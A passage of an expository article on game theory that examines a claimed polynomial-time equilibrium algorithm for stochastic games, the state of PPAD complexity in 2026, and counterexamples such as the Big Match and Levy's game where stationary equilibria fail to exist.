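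In these results, an equilibrium is approximate if no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. Such an equilibrium can be far from every exact one. With three or more players, finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium is complete for a different class, FIXP, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to do this in polynomial time.

### Convergence rates do not bound the number of steps

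Sun and colleagues base their claim on three convergence rates. With fixed strategies, the error in the values shrinks by a factor of δ in each round. The gradient step is slower and takes a number of iterations polynomial in 1/ε. When the algorithm lowers the barrier, the remaining gains shrink by a factor of 1 − η per step, for some η > 0. The last two results assume that the algorithm converges to a non-singular point.

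If each step multiplies the error by 1 − η, reducing it to one hundred-thousandth of its size takes about 11.5/η steps when η is small. With η = 0.1 it takes exactly 110 steps, and with η = 2⁻⁵⁰ about 13 quadrillion. The proof shows that a suitable η exists for each game, but an FPTAS requires a lower bound on η that shrinks no faster than 1 over a polynomial in the size of the game, and the paper doesn't give one.

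Non-singularity does not give a uniform lower bound on the distance to the nearest other equilibrium. Consider the one-shot game that pays both players 1 at (A,A), a small ε at (B,B), and 0 otherwise. The equilibrium (B,B) is regular for every positive ε, but the mixed equilibrium plays A with probability ε/(1 + ε), so it approaches (B,B) as ε shrinks. With ε = 2⁻ⁿ, the game takes about n digits to write down, while the distance between the two equilibria shrinks exponentially in n. This game is easy to solve, but it shows that a local rate can depend on a distance that is exponentially small in the size of the game.

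The rates also apply only once the algorithm is close to an equilibrium. To get there, it has to follow a path that may turn many times. Moving along a fibre avoids a singular point, but it puts the algorithm on a different curve and can raise the barrier parameters it had just lowered. The paper does not bound the number of such moves or show that each one brings the algorithm closer to an equilibrium.

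Sun and colleagues discuss why their method need not follow an exponentially long line in End-of-the-Line. They turn the graph into a game, and the path on the equilibrium bundle then runs through a space with twice as many dimensions as the space that encodes the line. This path is different from the line, but it could also be exponentially long. Lemke–Howson paths can be exponentially long even though every step is easy.

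The 2026 paper fills some of these gaps. Sun notes that the barrier must sometimes rise for the algorithm to stay on the original curve, and proves that a path with finitely many segments leads to a solution and avoids singular points. In the abstract, Sun claims "global linear convergence", meaning that the error shrinks at a fixed rate along the whole path instead of only near the end. Sun does not mention PPAD or polynomial time there.

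An algorithm with global linear convergence can still take exponential time. The rate depends on how close the path comes to a singular point. Sun proves that this distance is positive by using the fact that the path and the set of singular points are compact and disjoint, but the proof gives no explicit lower bound. The "finitely many" segments could also be exponentially many.

Sun's reduction to a standard form can also enlarge the problem exponentially, because it uses one coordinate for each corner of the set of strategies. In a stochastic game with three players, three states and three actions, a profile consists of nine probability distributions over three actions each. It has only 27 probabilities, but the set of strategies has 3⁹ = 19,683 corners. A two-player one-shot game with n actions each has only n² corners, so the main problem in that case is the unknown length of the path.

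### Two thousand random games

Sun and colleagues tested their algorithm on 2,000 random stochastic games with three players, three states and three actions, and it converged to an equilibrium in every one. Each game has 243 payoffs and 18 probabilities that can vary freely. If the games are independent draws, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the algorithm fails on fewer than 0.15 per cent of games drawn in the same way.

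This is good evidence that the method works on small random games, where value iteration often fails, but it doesn't show that the running time is polynomial, because all the games have the same size. Even a method that took one step for every combination of 18 binary choices would need only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 steps. Measuring how running time grows requires varying the number of players, states and actions.

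Later experiments used larger problems. *A linearly convergent algorithm for variational inequalities based on fiber bundle* reports success on 2,000 random problems with 100 dimensions. Sun's 2026 paper reports that the algorithm reached a precision of 10⁻⁵ on all 6,400 random instances, which had up to 1,024 dimensions.

Random problems may still be much easier than the worst ones. PPAD-hardness proofs use games whose payoffs encode a long line in a huge graph, and payoffs drawn independently at random are very unlikely to have this structure. A better test would run the algorithm on games from these proofs and measure how the number of steps grows with n. Exponential growth on a single family of games would refute the claim for this algorithm, but no finite number of successes could prove it.

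### What is known about PPAD in late 2026

Nobody has proved that PPAD differs from FP. A computer can quickly check a proposed end of a line, so a proof that End-of-the-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. So nobody can yet rule out Sun and colleagues' conclusion, even though their argument does not support it.

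The evidence against PPAD = FP comes partly from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Nir Bitansky and co-authors, which shows that PPAD is hard if two problems, learning with errors and iterated squaring, are as hard as cryptographers believe. If PPAD = FP, cryptographers are wrong about at least one of them.

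For two players and a fixed precision ε, the best general method has been known since 2003. With N actions, it takes about N^(log N/ε²) time, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to prove that this running time is nearly optimal, even as ε shrinks, if two conjectures about PPAD hold, one of which is that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time.

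That conjecture is modelled on the exponential time hypothesis, under which deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of October 25, 2026 that refutes the hypothesis. One can write the search for the end of a line as such a formula, so the refutation may also weaken Golowich's lower bound. The refutation does not imply PPAD = FP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still take far more than polynomial time. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat existing methods in practice.

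Researchers are still working on much weaker guarantees than an FPTAS. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a precision of about 0.3095. Li and Li describe getting below 1/3 as a long-standing open problem. Sun and colleagues' claimed algorithm would reach 0.3, 0.01 or any other fixed precision in polynomial time.

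## Counterexamples where existence or oddness fails

The existence and oddness theorems for stochastic games assume that players use stationary strategies, discount future payoffs and face finitely many states. If any one of these assumptions fails, a game can have infinitely many equilibria or none, and changing the payoffs slightly often does not fix the problem. These failures are therefore more serious than exceptions that occur only at particular payoffs, such as the one-shot game with two equilibria. They are also more serious than the doubt about families of games with tied payoffs, such as alternating-move games, which the oddness theorems do not cover.

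### Strategies that depend on history

Suppose two players repeat this prisoner's dilemma for ever, with a discount factor of δ = 3/4:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in the current period, whatever the other player does. The game has only one state, so its only stationary equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period.

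If strategies can depend on the past, there are many more equilibria. Any schedule in which both players cooperate or both defect in each period, with no two periods of defection in a row, gives an equilibrium. The players follow the schedule until someone departs from it, and then defect forever.

In a period of cooperation, a player who defects gets 2 now and nothing afterwards. A player who follows the schedule gets 1 now, plus the value of the rest of the schedule. At worst, the rest alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, and is worth δ²/(1 − δ²) = 9/7 today, so following the schedule yields at least 16/7, or about 2.29. In a period of defection, a player who cooperates alone loses 1 and triggers the punishment. So every such schedule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

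There are uncountably many of these schedules. For example, we can divide time into pairs of periods and choose for each pair whether the players cooperate in both periods or only in the first. These equilibria alone produce every total payoff from 16/7 to 4.

Choosing the payoffs generically does not reduce the number of equilibria. Every deviation leaves a player worse off by at least 2/7. Changing each payoff by less than 1/28 changes this loss by less than 2/7, so all the schedules remain equilibria throughout a region of games around this one.

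The players must be patient enough, however. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current period by 1, so a player cooperates only if this raises the discounted value of their future payoffs by at least 1. In equilibrium, a player's average payoff per period is at least 0, since the player could defect in every period, and at most 3/2, since the opponent's average must also be at least 0. Cooperating can therefore raise the discounted value of future payoffs by at most (3/2)δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 if δ is below 2/5. For such δ, permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

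Existence never fails here, because a stationary equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players can use strategies that depend on more of the history. When players are patient, there are infinitely many equilibria, so their number is neither odd nor even.

### Long-run averages and the Big Match

Very patient players may care about the long-run average of their payoffs instead of a discounted total. The degree argument for oddness uses discounting in three places, and Fink's existence proof also needs δ below 1. The Big Match, a two-player game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, shows that existence can fail without discounting.

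In the version that Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018), in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, describe, player 1 hides one or two pebbles in each period and player 2 guesses the number. Player 1 loses a point if the guess is right and wins a point if it is wrong. The first time player 1 hides one pebble, both players' choices become permanent. These are player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the opposite:

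| | Guess one | Guess two |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide one** | −1 for ever | 1 for ever |
| **Hide two** | −(−1) = 1, play continues | −1, play continues |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0 by guessing one or two with equal probability. No stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than −1. If player 1 hides one pebble with a positive probability p in every period, player 2 can always guess one. Player 1 will eventually hide one pebble and lose a point in every period from then on. If p = 0, player 2 can always guess two, and player 1 loses a point in every period.

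The game has no stationary equilibrium. If p is positive, player 2's best reply is always to guess one, but then player 1 prefers p = 0. If p = 0, player 2's best reply is always to guess two, but then player 1 prefers to hide one pebble. These preferences are strict, so the cycle remains if the payoffs change slightly. A whole region of games around this one therefore has no stationary equilibria, so both existence and oddness fail there.

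With discounting, player 1 does have an optimal stationary strategy, which is to hide one pebble with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This is 1/11 for δ = 0.9 and 1/101 for δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the probability approaches 0, but no strategy is worse for player 1 than the limit strategy of never hiding one pebble. The limit argument fails because the long-run average is not continuous in p at p = 0. Play is certain to become permanent eventually for every positive p, but never does for p = 0.

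Knowing the date does not help player 1 either. Suppose player 1 fixes in advance the probability of stopping (hiding one pebble for the first time) in each period. For any ε > 0, there is a date after which the remaining probability of stopping is less than ε. Player 2 can guess one until that date and two from then on. If player 1 stops before the date, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, player 1 almost certainly never stops and loses every period from that date on.

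Player 1 needs to react to player 2's guesses. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies that guarantee an average of at least −ε, for any ε > 0, by recording how often player 2 has made each guess. Hansen and colleagues proved that a clock and a single bit of memory are enough, although a clock alone or any finite memory alone is worthless.

Their strategy divides play into blocks that slowly lengthen. At the start of each block, the bit is set to allow player 1 to stop. Each time player 1 wins a point, the bit switches with a small probability, which rules out stopping until the next block. While stopping is allowed, player 1 stops with a small probability that rises during the block. Player 2 can make stopping bad for player 1 only by guessing one, but each such guess gives player 1 a point and makes stopping less likely. If player 2 guesses two instead, player 1 becomes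 more likely to stop at a moment when stopping wins.

No strategy guarantees exactly 0, so the Big Match has no exact Nash equilibrium, even with unlimited memory. Approximate equilibria exist, but player 1's strategy has to depend on the history of play.

### Three players and equilibria that cycle

In the Big Match, the difficulty is to guarantee a payoff against an opponent. With three players, stationary equilibria can also fail to exist because the players want to quit in turn. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*, studied a game in which each of three players continues or quits in every period. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the players then receive these payoffs in every period for ever:

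| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player receives 0 while the game continues. If a player quits alone, that player receives 1 and the next player in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 receives 3.

To see that there is no stationary equilibrium, suppose first that nobody ever quits. Everyone then gets 0, and any player would do better to quit and get 1. So someone must quit with positive probability. By symmetry, we can assume that no one is more likely to quit than player 3. If players 2 and 3 quit with probabilities y and z in each period, player 1 gets 1 − z from quitting and

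z(3 − 2y)/(y + z − yz)

from always continuing. Since y is at most z, the second payoff is at least 1, so player 1 never quits. If player 2 quits with positive probability, player 3 would rather wait and get 3, but player 3 does quit by assumption. So player 2 never quits either. Player 3 then quits alone and player 2 gets 0, although player 2 would get 1 by quitting.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze also proved that, for small ε, the game does not even have a stationary ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Nearby games therefore have no stationary equilibrium, since such an equilibrium would be a stationary ε-equilibrium of this game.

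If strategies can depend on the date, there is a simple equilibrium. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first period, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. At the start, the players' expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting. If player 1 always continues instead, each cycle has a 1/2 chance that player 2 ends the game, which gives player 1 nothing, and a 1/4 chance that player 3 ends it, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. Otherwise the cycle starts again. Always continuing is therefore also worth 1, so player 1 is willing to mix. During player 1's turn, player 2 expects 2 from waiting but only 1/2 from quitting, and player 3 expects 1 from either.

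According to Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, all equilibria of this game are cyclic. Players in the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues discount future payoffs, so that game has a stationary equilibrium as well as a cyclic one.

Discounting would restore a stationary equilibrium here too. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, there is one in which each player quits with a probability of about 0.074 per period. With δ = 0.99, the probability is about 0.0096. As δ approaches 1, the players' average payoffs approach 1, but their strategies approach never quitting, which gives them a payoff of 0. As in the Big Match, the limit of the discounted equilibria is not an equilibrium.

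A two-player game can also lack a stationary equilibrium even when the players take turns and have much simpler aims. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) gives an example in which each player only wants play to stay within a given set of states forever. The game has stationary ε-equilibria but no exact one. Every finite game of this kind does have an exact equilibrium if the players can use a shared memory of one bit per player.

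### What is known without discounting

Since stationary strategies are not enough, researchers have looked for approximate equilibria in which players may use the whole history. The usual goal is a uniform equilibrium, which requires, for every ε > 0, a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game, with payoffs that hardly depend on the length.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a value in this sense, so each player has a strategy that comes within ε of it. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game, zero-sum or not, has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Eilon Solan had proved the same in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state and never returns to it. The game with the cyclic equilibrium is one of these.

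For more general games with three or more players, the question is open. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, July 2026) calls it a foundational open problem in game theory. Some special classes are easier. Matthew Sobel showed in 1971, for example, that stationary equilibria exist under long-run averages if play can get from any state to any other, whatever stationary strategies the players use. The Big Match violates this condition because play can enter a state it cannot leave.

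The most recent progress concerns absorbing games in which every player's payoff is zero until the game ends and positive once it does. In December 2025, Solan and Vieille proved in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* that such a game has a uniform equilibrium payoff if the combinations of actions that keep it going meet a certain condition.

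Two action combinations that keep the game going are linked if they differ in only one player's action. These links divide the combinations into groups, and a group is rectangular if it consists of every combination of some set of actions for each player. The theorem requires that no group be rectangular. For instance, if two players each wait or act, and the game ends only if both act, the three combinations that keep it going form one group. This group is not rectangular because it lacks the combination in which both act. In the game of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, only one combination keeps the game going. A single combination is always rectangular, so the theorem does not apply.

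If a group is not rectangular, it contains a point from which the game ends only when at least two players change their actions together. The proof uses these joint changes to build a long strategy backwards. Given the players' expected later payoffs, it finds an approximate equilibrium for a limited number of periods, during which the game ends with positive probability. The payoffs of this equilibrium then serve as the expected later payoffs for the preceding periods. Threats of punishment deter deviations from the strategy.

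Existence is easier to prove if players can coordinate through signals. Solan and Vieille showed in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which a device sends each player a private signal in every period. Solan and Solan proved that public signals are enough in games where each player has one quitting action and one or more ways to continue, if payoffs are never negative and are 0 until someone quits. In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille extend this result to all games that pay nothing until they end and positive amounts afterwards, even if the games have many non-final states.

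### Infinitely many states

With discounting and a countably infinite set of states, a stationary equilibrium still exists if payoffs are bounded, but the number of equilibria need not be finite. Suppose the players face the coordination game in every state and cannot influence which state comes next. They can then choose (A,A) or (B,B) separately in each state. This gives uncountably many stationary equilibria, all of which persist under small changes in the payoffs.

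Existence can also fail with a continuum of states. A stationary strategy must then be measurable, which roughly means regular enough for expected payoffs to be well defined. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) constructs a game whose equilibrium conditions are so intricate that no measurable strategy can satisfy them.

A state in Levy's game consists of an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs and the name of the player whose turn it is. That player chooses L or R. One of the choices ends the game, and the other deletes the first sign and passes the turn to the next player:

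| First sign | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Plus** | earns 0, play continues | earns 0.3, game ends |
| **Minus** | earns 0.7, game ends | earns 0, play continues |

In addition, if the next player chooses L, the previous player receives 1/δ, which is worth 1 after discounting. Continuing is therefore worth ℓ, the probability that the next player chooses L. The players take turns in a fixed order, and there are so many of them that payoffs from a player's next turn hardly matter. Eight players are enough for δ = 1/2, and 58 for δ = 0.9.

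If the first sign is plus, a player prefers L when ℓ is above 0.3 and R when it is below, so the player wants to match the next player when that player is almost certain to choose one action. If the first sign is minus, the player prefers L when ℓ is below 0.7 and R when it is above, so the player wants to do the opposite of the next player.

Mixing does not avoid the problem. Every ℓ is above 0.3 or below 0.7, so the player has a clear preference in at least one of the two states that can lead to the same next state. A state in which the player mixes substantially must also lead to another such state, because a nearly certain choice by the next player would give the current player a clear preference. If a fraction m of all states involved substantial mixing, the states that follow them would make up a fraction 2m, since only one of the two possible predecessors of each can be a mixing state.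 These following states are also mixing states, so 2m is at most m, and m must be zero.

In almost every state, then, each player chooses one of L and R with near certainty, and every minus sign reverses the relation between one player's choice and the next. Changing any one sign in the sequence must therefore switch the current player's choice between L and R. The strategy would have to depend on whether an infinite sequence contains an odd or even number of minus signs, but a typical sequence contains infinitely many.

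No measurable rule can do this. If each sign is set by a fair coin toss, changing the first sign exchanges the sequences that lead to L with those that lead to R, so each set has probability 1/2. Swapping two signs changes either none or two of them, so the choice stays the same. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, any set of sequences unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1, which contradicts the probability of 1/2.

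Small changes in payoffs, transition probabilities or the discount factor do not restore existence. Levy also shows that the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε and no stationary correlated equilibrium. Nor is there a subgame-perfect equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state and date. But there is a simple equilibrium in strategies with memory. The first player plans to choose L, and the planned choice then changes whenever play passes a minus sign. The players can keep count because the number of minus signs since the start is finite. They cannot do this with stationary strategies, because the state contains only the signs still to come.

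### A second example and its correction

Levy's game depends on deterministic transitions. Many economic models include noise, which gives the next state a probability density with respect to some fixed measure. Levy notes that stationary ε-equilibria and stationary correlated equilibria exist under this condition. Levy's paper also gave a second example, meant to show that an exact stationary Nash equilibrium can still fail to exist.

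That example used the six-sided loop of equilibria from Kohlberg and Mertens. For each point of the loop, it required a small payoff change, varying continuously with the point, that left all equilibria of the changed game far from that point. Andrew McLennan noticed that one of the changed games had equilibria that Levy had missed. He also proved, using the fixed-point index, that no finite game allows such a construction.

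Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, give a new example that does work. It has eight players, and it has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor. Two of the players, A and B, face this game, in which the last two numbers are the approximate payoffs of two others, C and D:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
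| **Up** | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The equilibria form a chain from (Up, Left) through (Up, Middle) and (Down, Middle) to (Down, Right). C and D never both get 0 on this chain. A small payoff change can make any of these four corners the only equilibrium, and so can give C and D any combination of positive and negative payoffs.

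The state is a number t between 0 and 1. From t, play either ends or moves to a random point between t and 1, and payoffs shrink as t approaches 1. Let W(t) be the pair of C's and D's expected payoffs, each added up over all states from t to 1. The remaining players' incentives lead A and B to almost always play the corner that gives C and D payoffs opposite in sign to W(t).

As t increases, the payoffs at t drop out of the total. These payoffs point away from W(t), so removing them must make W longer all the way to t = 1. But W(1) = 0 because no states remain at t = 1, and a length cannot increase to zero. W cannot be zero throughout either, because C and D never both get 0.

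An equilibrium could still exist if W(t) lay exactly on the border between two combinations of signs, because the players who select the corner would then be indifferent and could mix. To prevent this, Levy and McLennan rotate the borders slightly as t changes, by an angle that varies as erratically as a Brownian path. W changes too smoothly to follow such a border, so it meets the border only on a set of measure zero.

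This example still has stationary ε-equilibria and correlated equilibria, as well as equilibria with memory. Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak proved in 2016 that games with finitely many actions and densities of this kind have equilibria in which players condition only on the current and previous states.

### How noise restores existence

As in games with finitely many states, a public coin toss would make the auxiliary games' sets of equilibrium payoffs convex, but the result would be only a correlated equilibrium. He and Sun found conditions under which randomness in the state can replace the coin toss.

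Suppose each state includes a noise component, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of the past. In the coordination game, the players can choose A when the noise is below 1/2 and B otherwise. Before they see the noise, each has an expected payoff of 1.5, as with a public coin toss. The strategy is still stationary because the noise is part of the current state.

He and Sun's general condition, a "decomposable coarser transition kernel", lets the noise depend to some extent on the past. For example, the distribution of demand may depend on whether a firm entered the market in the previous period. The density of the next state must be a finite sum of products, each with two factors. The first factor can depend on the previous state and actions, but it depends on the next state only through coarse information about it. The second factor does not depend on the past. Given the coarse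 information, enough variation must remain in the next state to replace a coin toss.

Levy and McLennan's game violates this condition. From each t, play can move to a uniformly random point between t and 1, so expected future payoffs are averages over these intervals. Together, the averages determine the payoffs in almost every state, so a mixture of equilibria cannot be replaced by switching between them from state to state. He and Sun also show that their condition is tight for proofs that work through the auxiliary games.

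The noise restores the existence of an equilibrium, but there can still be infinitely many. In the coordination game with noise, the players can choose A on any measurable set of noise values and B on the rest, and each such set gives a stationary equilibrium.
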